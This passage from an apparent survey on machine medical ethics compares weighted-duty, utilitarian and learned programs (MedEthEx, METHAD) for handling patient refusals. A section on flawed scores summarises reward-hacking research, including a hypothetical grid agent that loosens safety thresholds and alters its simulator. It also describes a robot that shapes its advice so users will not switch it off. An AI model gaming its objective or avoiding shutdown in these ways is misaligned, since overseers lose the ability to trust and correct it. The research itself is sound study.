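Addition also ignores who gets what. The total is the same whether five patients gain 5 units each or one gains 25 and the other four gain nothing. A justice goal could distinguish the two cases, but the 2012 program has none. Total utility doesn't distinguish them either. A utilitarian prefers equal shares only when they raise the total, for instance because an hour of care does more for someone who has had none. A goal that penalised unequal shares for their own sake might make the robot fairer, but it would also make the score a less accurate estimate of total utility.

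### When respecting a refusal lowers welfare

Better beliefs and a rule for adding could fix most of these errors. The disagreement over a competent refusal is different because the program is designed to depart from total utility in that case.

On the invented figures for the antibiotic case, trying again had an expected utility of 55 and accepting the refusal had 10. Suppose the patient refuses for religious reasons but would have a good life after treatment, so that these figures still hold. The experts would have the carer accept the refusal, although its expected utility is 45 units lower. The autonomy rule makes the program follow the experts. If the figures are right, the program cannot both match the expert verdict and maximise expected utility.

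Utilitarians can dispute the figures by counting autonomy as part of welfare. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the ethicists Lucas and Comstock (2015), who want care robots to calculate welfare directly, argue that a feeling of control over oneself is critical to a good life and that losing freedom makes people less happy. This is plausible, but the effect would have to be large. In the original figures, the distress of renewed pressure is 5 units. Accepting scores higher only if the pressure lowers the patient's welfare by more than 50 units, half the combined value of his survival to him and his family.

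Patients may also be better judges of their own good than their carers are. In the earlier variant of the case, life after breaking a religious prohibition was worth −10 to the patient instead of 80, so trying again was worth only 1. A carer who is unsure whether −10 or 80 is right should accept the refusal if the chance that the patient is right exceeds five in six. The chance may well be that high for a thoughtful adult with settled beliefs.

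Another reply is that people who expect hospitals to override them may lose trust in medicine and stay away. If a death counts as a loss of 100 units, trying again to persuade 1,000 such patients gains 45,000 units, so accepting their decisions would do better only if the policy caused more than 450 deaths through lost trust. A second attempt at persuasion seems unlikely to cause that many, though forced treatment could do much more damage.

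The replies are stronger together. If pressure harms the patient by 20 units, he has a one-half chance of being right about his own life, and lost trust does 5 units of harm per patient, then trying again is worth 8 units and accepting is worth 10.

Others hold that carers must respect autonomy whatever the utility. The patient's right to decide, which Buchanan and Brock cite, doesn't weaken as the carer's forecast improves. The two views differ most clearly over a patient who has no family, whose treatment nobody else will hear about, and who would certainly be glad of it afterwards. All three utilitarian replies fail for him, yet his refusal is still competent. A utilitarian can answer that carers almost never know they are facing such a patient and would do more harm by looking for one. That would justify a firm rule on utilitarian grounds, but it is a claim about what happens across many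 refusals, and Pontier and Hoorn offer no evidence for it.

### The case for calculating welfare

Lucas and Comstock call their theory satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It holds that happiness is the only good, that everyone's happiness counts equally, and that an act is right if it produces enough happiness. In their chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, a book that Pontier co-edited, they answer Anderson and Anderson's defence of duties. They argue that human agents have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human agents, so artificial agents have only that one overriding duty.

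Someone might reject the second premise and add a duty for machines always to defer to human judgment. Lucas and Comstock refuse to add this duty because human judgment is prone to prejudice and bias. That is a reason to distrust people, but it doesn't show that a particular machine is more trustworthy.

Lucas and Comstock also consider the objection that moral values resist numbers. In the example, John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. Any amount would offend George, because John has misunderstood what friendship is. Lucas and Comstock reply that every machine ethics, including one based on duties, has to put numbers on values, and that patients manage to rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor insists. The first point is fair against the weighted reasoner, whose beliefs are also numerical. The pain scale helps less, because two patients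 who both answer 6 may be in different amounts of pain, and adding up utility across people requires a common unit.

The theory is unclear about how much happiness is enough. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defines an adequate decision as one that makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness, but concludes that machines have a duty to produce the greatest good, which requires maximising. This difference affects the choice between the two drugs. If the test applies to expected welfare, both drugs pass it, so an agent that may act on any adequate option could give the patient drug B.

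Direct expected-utility maximisation counts everyone's welfare equally. If Paul has a small, tolerable pain and Peter will die without the same medicine, the doctor should give it to Peter. A weighted reasoner that scored only its own patient, Paul, would give it to Paul. But Lucas and Comstock write that a care robot will have to put its own patient's welfare first to win that patient's trust, and they don't explain how it could do this while counting Peter equally.

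Lucas and Comstock's main example is Edith, an elderly patient who is late taking her medicine. EthEl, a robot that Anderson and Anderson designed, has to decide whether to remind her. In Lucas and Comstock's illustration, a reminder in the first hour scores −1 for autonomy and 0 for the other duties, while silence scores 2 for autonomy, so EthEl stays silent. Later, when missing the medicine threatens Edith's health, a reminder scores 2 each for non-maleficence and beneficence and −1 for autonomy, so EthEl reminds her. HedonMed, the imagined robot that Lucas and Comstock would prefer, calculates happiness and reaches the same decisions about Edith. The robots differ when a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. On their reading, EthEl never overrides such a refusal, while HedonMed does on the rare occasions when welfare requires it.

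HedonMed follows the principle that a robot satisfies the duty to respect autonomy whenever it satisfices welfare. The argument for this is that no informed, reasonable person would accept an intrusion on Edith's autonomy that was against her overall interests. That may be true, but the principle also requires every reasonable person to accept the intrusions that *are* in her interests, and a reasonable Jehovah's Witness might not. Lucas and Comstock explicitly set aside how far a robot's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views, so they don't address the case on which the two methods differ most.

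HedonMed does give duties a temporary role. If it lacks the time or information to finish its calculation, it falls back on rules of thumb, as Hare recommended for people. In one example, a hospice patient considers morphine. Some relatives warn that it will dull his mind and set a poor example, while others answer that it relieves fear and that addiction hardly matters at the end of life. Nobody can settle the facts in time, so the patient may follow simple rules, such as taking what the doctor prescribes. HedonMed would keep calculating, and its final result would replace the rule. The weighted reasoner's duties also have a utilitarian justification, but they stay in force however much the hospital learns.

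According to Lucas and Comstock, Anderson and Anderson keep duties because several duties reflect the complexity of moral deliberation better than a single principle, combine the strengths of theories about consequences and theories about duty, adapt better to different fields, and allow needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock agree that a robot should start with duties, since it will start with little information. But they think the appeal to needed exceptions begs the question, because utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether an exception is needed.

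The charge is reasonable, though it applies to both sides. Lucas and Comstock recommend their own theory partly because it gives intuitively correct answers in established cases, so they cannot consistently dismiss the intuitions it fails to match. Anderson and Anderson, for their part, acknowledge that a theory of prima facie duties is neither consistent nor complete without a principle for deciding between the duties. They looked for such a principle by generalising from intuitions about particular cases and testing the result on further cases.

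### Scores that leave something out

The weighted score leaves out fairness and often other people's welfare. How much this matters depends on how thoroughly a program searches for a high score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value until it can go no higher. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

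The main theorem identifies when the gains cannot outweigh the losses. Roughly, if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any given level. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, because each further increase in the proxy's attributes adds less utility while the omitted attributes become scarce.

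Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A robot told to raise only revenue and engagement first increases the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5 if the robot shifts resources evenly. But it continues until revenue and engagement reach their maximum of about 7.1 each. Nothing is then left for the other two, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

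The 2012 program doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It compares two actions listed by a person, chooses once and stops, and it keeps every belief between −1 and 1. The danger would grow if an engineer used the same score to search through thousands of possible plans. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. If all the available actions are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best-scoring of two actions is overrated by 0.11 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by 0.65.

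Optimising a flawed score doesn't always make outcomes worse. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, true quality can rise steadily as selection becomes more intense, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple harmless case, a score that overrates every option by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation does harm when very large errors are more common than very large amounts of real value, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors. The weighted reasoner's fixed belief scale gives it some protection from this, but also makes it ignore real extremes such as the 500-unit loss.

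Even a weighted sum that gives most of its weight to the right thing can pick the worst option. In a numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a score gives a weight of 0.6 to how acceptable an answer is and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often it occurs | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
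| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Someone who checked the score on ordinary answers would mostly see the first two and conclude that the score works, but a system that searches for the highest score picks the third. Testing on six typical medical cases could mislead in the same way.

Experiments with language models have produced declines of this kind. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's training score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between two early checkpoints, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 0.43.

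Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested sums of separate goals, so their results are closer to the weighted reasoner. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, in some cases also rewarding short answers. One model solved 63 per cent of the test problems within four attempts when trained only for correctness. With equal rewards for correctness and brevity, it solved 22 per cent, and its answers shrank to a bare guess. When correctness had nine times the weight of brevity, it still solved only 21 per cent. In another test, with a reward for negative answers, the same weighting protected this model but not a smaller one.

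A gated reward, which gave credit for brevity only if the answer was correct, worked better. The model then solved 58 per cent, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than with training for correctness alone. The consensus in medical ethics has a similar structure, because harm and benefit can justify challenging a patient's refusal only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous. But Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to how easily the model could earn the secondary reward during training, and the weighted reasoner is not trained. Their result supports using priorities rather than weights in systems that learn from a score, provided that someone has correctly identified which goal comes first.

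Giving something too much weight can also cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that maximises its average reward over time. The agent gets a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then go a long time without any. If the objective also gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, the agent gets a higher average by staying in that state forever. If autonomy matters only because it makes people happy, as Lucas and Comstock believe, a separate autonomy goal likewise rewards a means as if it were an end, and may count the same happiness twice. But if autonomy matters in itself, it is a mistake to leave it out of the utility calculation.

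Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals. Each revised proxy should cover what the person cares about most in the current situation. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. A hospital using this second remedy would change the weights as conditions change, for example by giving more weight to fairness when nurses are scarce, which a fixed set of weights doesn't allow.

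### Where direct calculation goes wrong

Direct calculation avoids these errors only if its inputs are accurate. In the two-drug example, B has the higher expected utility if the fatal reaction affects fewer than one patient in 256. Suppose the true rate is one in a hundred and a doctor has records of 100 patients who took B. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them had the reaction. If the doctor then enters a risk of zero, direct calculation gives B an expected utility of 12, and the doctor makes the same mistake as the nurse who considered only the most likely outcome.

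HedonMed would need far more information than drug records provide. Lucas and Comstock assume that it has all the necessary information about Edith's physical and psychological state. They accept that their theory requires a large amount of data and technology that did not exist when they wrote. Faster computers can process more data about a patient's feelings without making those feelings easier to observe.

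Utilitarians disagree about how to measure well-being. Lucas and Comstock count happiness, while others count the satisfaction of a person's desires. If a robot talks a believer into taking the antibiotic, he might live happily for decades and still have lost the life he wanted. Trying again could be worth 55 measured by his happiness but 1 measured by his desires. If accepting is worth 10, the choice of measure determines which action is better. More accurate forecasting would not settle which measure to use. Whoever enters the weighted reasoner's beneficence belief must also choose a measure, but for a fully autonomous patient the autonomy rule usually determines the outcome regardless.

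An agent with the wrong measure of well-being is also optimising a proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, making such an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their example, a software agent for an electricity grid aims to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout, whereas an incompetent agent would do little damage.

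The proof makes strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, whereas a carer who knows that one patient hates pain can guess that others do too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but not to every way of generalising. They also prove that an agent with limited capabilities and a poor objective can still do better than one that knows nothing. A bedside robot that chooses between two ways of talking to a patient is closer to the limited agent.

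Duties protect against this problem only if they apply to the action itself. Autonomy meets this condition in the 2012 program, since a carer can tell whether the robot accepted a refusal without waiting to see what happens. Non-maleficence and beneficence depend on outcomes, so a capable agent could exploit errors in how they are measured, just as it could with a measure of happiness.

Finally, a large sum is hard to check. If a program reports 55 for trying again and 10 for accepting, a doctor cannot tell whether the patient's survival, the family's relief or a doubtful probability produced the difference. Jeremy could display its entries for three people in a small table, but nobody could read a table covering twenty people and hundreds of possible futures at the bedside. The weighted reasoner shows only three beliefs per action, so a doctor can at least see that harm decided the result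 and dispute the number assigned to it, although the forecasts behind that number remain hidden.

HedonMed would be even harder to check, because Lucas and Comstock want it to consider how people will react to its advice. If it predicted that a recommendation would seem so inhumane that its users would switch it off, it would recommend something else. A doctor who agreed with its advice could not tell whether the advice served the patient or merely avoided an objection.

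| Issue | Weighted duties (2012 program) | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Small risk of disaster | Overlooked if beliefs describe the likeliest outcome | Included if the probability is roughly right |
| Several people | No rule for adding scores | Adds up everyone's well-being |
| Unequal shares | No check without a justice goal | Matter only if they change the total |
| Competent refusal | Autonomy rule normally accepts it | Accepted only if that raises expected utility |
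| Likely omissions | Fairness and other people's welfare | Whatever the measure of well-being misses |
| Inputs | Three beliefs per action | Probabilities and well-being for everyone affected |
| Ease of checking | Few numbers, with hidden forecasts | Explicit forecasts, but too many to read in large cases |

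## Systems that learn the balance from cases

Pontier and Hoorn set their weights by hand. Two other programs learn how to balance the same three duties from cases that ethicists have judged, though neither estimates utility. MedEthEx (2006) learns a short list of rules, and METHAD (2022) learns 54 weights in a small network.

### MedEthEx and its four training cases

MedEthEx gives advice on the dilemma that Pontier and Hoorn later used in their tests, whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again. Anderson and colleagues describe each action with three whole numbers from −2 to 2, one per duty. Autonomy can take only three values: −1 for trying again, 1 for accepting a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, and 2 for accepting one that is fully autonomous. It is never 0, because the dilemma always involves autonomy, and never −2, because the worker never forces treatment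 on anyone.

The worker answers questions about the case in an interface, which converts the answers into numerical levels for each duty, using knowledge the designers obtained from ethicists. Pontier and Hoorn don't describe a step like this.

MedEthEx then subtracts one action's values from the other's. For the religious patient with the fatal infection, accepting has the values −2 for non-maleficence, −2 for beneficence and 2 for autonomy, while trying again has 2, 2 and −1. Subtracting the values for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and 3.

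The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit a set of labelled examples. Anderson and colleagues gave it four cases with known answers, and swapped the two actions in each case to make four wrong examples. The rules had to cover every correct example and no wrong one. The method produced one rule from each case:

| Training case | Better action | Differences: non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy | Minimum differences in the learned rule |
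|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal, fatal infection | Accept | −4, −4, 3 | autonomy 3 |
| False rumours, minor symptoms | Accept | 0, −2, 2 | non-maleficence −1, beneficence −3, autonomy −1 |
| Denial of cancer | Try again | 2, 2, −2 | non-maleficence 1, autonomy −2 |
| Resignation, growth on the face | Try again | 0, 4, −2 | beneficence 3, autonomy −2 |

One action supersedes the other if it meets every minimum in at least one row. A duty missing from a row can have any value.

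Pontier and Hoorn's weights and the medical consensus disagree about the confused patient who refuses a wrist support and risks a sprain, so his case is a useful test. Trying again has the values 1, 0 and −1, and accepting the refusal has −1, 0 and 1, so the differences in favour of trying again are 2, 0 and −2. The first two rules fail because the autonomy difference is too low. The third holds because 2 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2, so trying again supersedes accepting. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, 0 and 2, which satisfy no rule. MedEthEx therefore advises the worker to try again, in line with the consensus.

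The same check gives exactly one answer in each of the 18 possible cases. The first rule settles the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, and the other three settle two, six and one. Together, the rules express the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn later used to rank the goals: challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it involves any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

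There are only four cases, but the first is well chosen. The religious patient faces the worst harm and the greatest loss of benefit on the scale. If his autonomy outweighs both, a fully autonomous refusal should also prevail when less is at stake, so this verdict reasonably supports all nine answers.

The third rule goes further beyond the experts' judgments. It comes from the case of the man who denies his cancer, whose refusal leads to some harm and some loss of benefit. The experts judged that the two together justify a second attempt, but they did not judge whether harm alone would. The program dropped the condition on beneficence because it selects rules that restrict as few duties as possible. The same verdict could also come from a weighted sum in which the harm and the lost benefit are each modest but add up to a large total.

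Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the program's preference and say that other sets of rules could cover the cases. They count the wrist-support type of case among the correct ones, but they describe no such patient and report no ethicist's opinion about one. Pontier and Hoorn's weights fail in this case, but this is therefore only weak evidence against the weights.

### Why rules instead of weights

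Anderson and colleagues found linear weights too limited, and they also did not know in advance how the duties relate to each other. For example, one duty might outrank another only above some level of seriousness. Logical rules can state this kind of condition directly. A program can also check the rules for contradictions, and a person can read and revise them.

Weights do have one advantage. A weighted sum gives every action a score, so it can rank any number of actions, while MedEthEx's rules only compare two at a time. Suppose a robot could also force treatment or propose a compromise, with these invented values:

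| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Propose a compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force treatment | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Forcing treatment supersedes the compromise under the third rule, and the compromise supersedes accepting. But accepting supersedes forcing treatment under the first rule. These relationships form a circle, so the robot has no best action. This problem does not arise in MedEthEx, because it compares only two actions and neither involves force. Anderson and colleagues had said they did not yet know whether such relationships are transitive, meaning free of this kind of circle.

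### EthEl and GenEth

The next application was a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe how they programmed a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, typically a doctor.

The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how long each would take to develop. The robot uses these to recalculate the duty levels as time passes. For example, if missing a dose causes level 2 harm after eight hours and the harm grows evenly, it reaches level 1 after four hours. If the principle permits a reminder at level 1, the robot waits four hours before giving one. It contacts the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

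EthEl, the robot in Lucas and Comstock's example about Edith, is a planned fuller version that would look after residents throughout the day. It would also have a duty to maintain itself, so it would return to its charger when its battery ran low and nobody needed it.

Under the principle for reminders, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate beneficence. Unlike the principle MedEthEx learned, this one doesn't require the decision to be less than fully autonomous, even though Anderson and Anderson assume that the patient is a competent adult. This may be reasonable, since a reminder is a small intrusion. But the first MedEthEx rule would prohibit challenging a fully autonomous refusal, which shows how much a learned principle depends on the dilemma that supplied its cases.

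Someone had to choose the three duties before MedEthEx could learn anything. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, extended the method so that the program also derives the ethically relevant features and the duties through dialogue with an ethicist. Their general tool for this is GenEth. According to *GENETH* (2014), the preference relation it produces is transitive, so a system can use it to sort a list of actions and pick the best. That would avoid the circle above, provided that the rules for the new dilemma are in fact transitive.

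### METHAD's network of concepts

Hospital ethics committees also consider many cases that don't involve a patient's refusal. Parents may want to stop a child's chemotherapy, or a patient may ask for a treatment that is unlikely to help. Meier and colleagues built METHAD to advise whether doctors should carry out, continue or stop a treatment in many kinds of cases.

METHAD takes 20 inputs, some of which Pontier and Hoorn combine into one number in their facilitation beliefs. The user enters how much a treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and separately how likely this is. The user does the same for possible harms. The patient can move a slider to show how much a longer life matters compared with a better one, and can say how much risk is acceptable. The inputs for autonomy are the patient's decision-making capacity (one of four levels), whether the patient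 is an adult, how well any advance directive fits the decision, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

This information enters a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes are named concepts joined by weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the patient, others represent the three principles, and an output node gives the recommendation as a number from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

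At each step, a node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds the results. An S-shaped curve then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights and a common version of the curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a step for the autonomy node could look like this:

Capacity 1 × 0.9 + adulthood 1 × 0.6 = 1.5, which the curve converts to 0.82

Suppose the patient refuses, so that autonomy counts against treatment with a weight of −0.9, and beneficence has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.6. The output node then calculates:

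0.9 × 0.6 + 0.82 × (−0.9) = −0.20, which the curve converts to 0.45

The real network repeats such steps until its values settle. METHAD counts an output of 0.5 or more as approval, so 0.45 would be advice against treatment.

The map is therefore still built from weighted sums. In this example, the last curve doesn't affect the direction of the advice, because it converts every positive sum to more than 0.5 and every negative sum to less. The earlier curves matter more because they stop any principle's value from exceeding 1, however large the benefit, so a sufficiently heavy weight on autonomy could work almost like a veto.

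A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It begins with many random sets of 54 numbers and measures how closely each set reproduces the ethicists' answers. It combines the best sets to make a new generation, occasionally changes some numbers at random, and repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving. Humans decide which concepts to include and which to connect.

Like Pontier and Hoorn, Meier and colleagues omitted justice, but they did so because they found no agreement on how to distribute medical resources fairly. Libertarians emphasise free choice, egalitarians equal access, communitarians the welfare of the community, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. National health systems differ in the same way, and so did countries' guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meier and colleagues therefore limited METHAD to the individual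 patient and left questions such as cost to the user.

### How often METHAD agrees with ethicists

The team needed cases with known answers. It took them from published collections, and where a collection gave no answer, the team's own ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The team had also considered court judgments, which Pontier and Widdershoven had used to test their model of autonomy, but rejected them because courts consider things irrelevant to medical ethics. It rejected surveys of the public because a survey can't convey enough detail about a patient.

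Meier and colleagues had 69 cases for training and testing their algorithm, METHAD. They also made copies of the cases with one fact changed at a time, so that the algorithm could learn which facts mattered. They tested it with three-fold cross-validation, training on two-thirds of the cases and testing on the remaining third, for three different splits with ten models each.

| Type of case | Number | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
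|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

On average, METHAD's output differed from the ethicists' answer by 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. These averages don't measure how often METHAD agreed with the ethicists. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong when the answer is 0.6, although the difference is only 0.15, while an output of 0.55 counts as right when the answer is 1, although the difference is 0.45.

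Unlike Pontier and Hoorn's test, this one uses cases that played no part in setting the weights, and the fall from 92 to 75 per cent shows why that matters. Each model had only 46 original cases to learn from, two-thirds of the 69, and more weights than that to set, so it could fit some cases closely without learning a principle that applied to others. In a test set of 23 cases, 75 per cent means about 17 correct answers. Meier and colleagues don't report how often a program that always recommended treatment would be right, so it is hard to say how good this result is.

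In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (2022), Hein, Meier and colleagues describe the match with the ethicists as fairly good and suggest using the system for teaching and informal guidance. On *METHAD*, the project's web page, Meier, Hein and colleagues give the same results, list 26 published responses to the project, and say that hundreds of new cases would be needed to make the advice more reliable.

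### Teaching a program to respect a refusal

METHAD performed particularly poorly when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment. It consistently rated treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. If the ethicists' answer was 0.1, for example, METHAD's output would be between 0.4 and 0.7. The upper part of that range amounts to advising forced treatment, whereas the worst Pontier and Hoorn's program could have done was recommend another conversation with the patient.

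Meier and colleagues attribute the error to the mix of training cases. Many cases paired a good chance of a much longer life and few side effects with a strong recommendation to treat, so the algorithm had difficulty learning that autonomy can override these considerations. The team reduced the error by adding more variants in which autonomy decides the case. This change may partly explain the high agreement on refusals in the table.

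MedEthEx learned the same exception from one patient. Its rules can set a minimum for autonomy and ignore the other duties, so the religious refusal was enough to produce a veto. METHAD can only adjust weights that also affect every other case, so it needs many examples to change them enough to learn the exception.

Pontier and Hoorn's bonus of 2 points is a third way to get this result. A hospital can read the rule, work out where it fails and predict what the robot will do. Extra training cases give no comparable guarantee for the next patient, whose combination of facts may be new. However, METHAD's output changes gradually as the patient's capacity changes, so a small doubt about capacity doesn't reverse a strong recommendation. The user can also treat an output near 0.5 as a sign that a case needs a closer look.

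The methods differ partly in how they present human judgment. Somebody noticed that METHAD gave the wrong answer when competent patients refused treatment, and added cases until it improved. That person's judgment determined the result as much as if they had written a rule, but it is spread across 54 weights.

A hospital that treats a competent patient's refusal as final has good reason to apply a written rule before consulting the learned network. The network could then advise on cases where the patient's capacity is in doubt, but the hospital would still have to decide how much capacity is enough.

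### Whose intuitions?

Both programs learn what ethicists think. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, warn against treating such intuitions as valid arguments. Their general concern is the naturalistic fallacy, which is drawing a conclusion about what people ought to do solely from facts about what they do or believe. To conclude that a robot should accept a refusal, we need a moral premise in addition to the fact that ethicists would accept it.

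Anderson and Anderson use the judgments of selected experts rather than those of people in general. They follow Ross, who compared the convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the observations on which a science relies. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) call this one of the better attempts to avoid the naturalistic fallacy. But they argue that nobody can check whether experts' intuitions are reliable without an independent way to identify correct principles, and that anyone who had such principles could give them to the machine directly.

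Some evidence also suggests that intuitions are unreliable. Experimental philosophers have found that irrelevant features of a situation affect people's moral judgments. Kim and colleagues add that professional ethicists' intuitions don't differ markedly from anyone else's, but this claim has weaker support. Hooker and Kim cite the same review for it in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, and concede in a footnote that the review compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions directly.

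Hooker and Kim also show that intuition enters before anyone gives a verdict. In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons count notification as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because notification doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. If they are right, the number for autonomy is wrong, and a learning program would build the mistake into its principle.

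Another of their objections applies better to the weighted score than to MedEthEx. They imagine a company that has a manager jailed on false testimony because this would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one unit each. To prevent this, they say, the violation of her autonomy would need a value of −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. That follows if the system adds up the values for each duty and the benefits have no upper limit. MedEthEx doesn't add the values, and under its first rule no amount of beneficence can outweigh a large enough difference in autonomy.

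The Andersons reply that they limit each program to a narrow field and train it on cases where ethicists agree. Where ethicists disagree, they think a machine should not decide on its own. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that if two duties are almost equally strong when time runs out, the machine can pick either. This handles a near tie but doesn't help when experts confidently disagree.

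Susan Leigh Anderson says in the same interview that machines should not copy ordinary human behaviour, because people often behave badly, and that applied ethicists have an expertise others lack. She has also come to accept a role for public opinion about technologies such as driverless cars. The Andersons test a learned principle on further cases, which can expose inconsistent judgments but would not reveal an error that all the ethicists share.

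Meier and colleagues say that ethics committees' decisions are not morally objective and that METHAD aims only to replicate the advice such committees typically give. The objection is weak against that aim, since showing students what a committee would probably say can be useful for teaching. It is much stronger if a hospital treats METHAD's output as the right answer.

Hooker and Kim instead derive principles from consistency. An agent who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. A thief who takes an unguarded watch because he can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with that reason took watches, shops would guard them. The agent must also not interfere with other people's plans, for instance by coercion. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent should choose the one it can rationally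 believe produces the most utility.

This defines the role of utility, but it doesn't clearly produce the experts' answer to the antibiotic case. Talking to a patient again doesn't coerce him or prevent him from refusing. If trying again passes both tests and has an expected utility of 55, against 10 for accepting his refusal, the robot should try again even though the refusal is fully autonomous. Hooker and Kim's principles would avoid relying on Buchanan and Brock's intuition here, but they would contradict it.

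### Verdicts and well-being

Pontier and Hoorn's claim about utility doesn't depend on whether intuitions can justify a moral principle. If following ethicists' verdicts increases total well-being, so will following a program that has learned those verdicts, even if the ethicists' reasons are poor. But neither program's results show whether following the verdicts has that effect.

MedEthEx's principle often departs from the patient's welfare as the system itself scores it. A rule that considered only harm and benefit to the patient, and tried again whenever either was at stake, would try again in 16 of the 18 cases. The learned principle does so in seven. In eight of the nine cases where the two rules disagree, the refusal is fully autonomous. A utilitarian could reduce the gap by counting the distress of renewed pressure or a loss of trust, but MedEthEx does not record these, except to the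 extent that its autonomy value includes them.

METHAD's difficulty with competent refusals supports the same conclusion. Before its designers added training cases to correct the problem, the network gave great weight to large medical gains even when a competent patient refused treatment. The designers treated this as an error because most ethicists would respect the refusal. The extra cases brought METHAD's judgments closer to those of the ethicists by making it less responsive to one measure of the patient's welfare. The training data don't include how the patients and everyone else would have fared, so they can't be used to determine whether the change also brought METHAD closer to total utility.

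METHAD's inputs include the size and probability of changes in the length and quality of a patient's life, which would allow a partial test. A researcher could calculate an expected gain for each of the 69 cases and count how often METHAD recommends the better option. A stronger test would follow real patients and ask them and their families about their well-being months later. A researcher could then train one copy of the network on those outcomes and another on the ethicists' answers, and compare the weights.

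## How people and language models weigh the same principles

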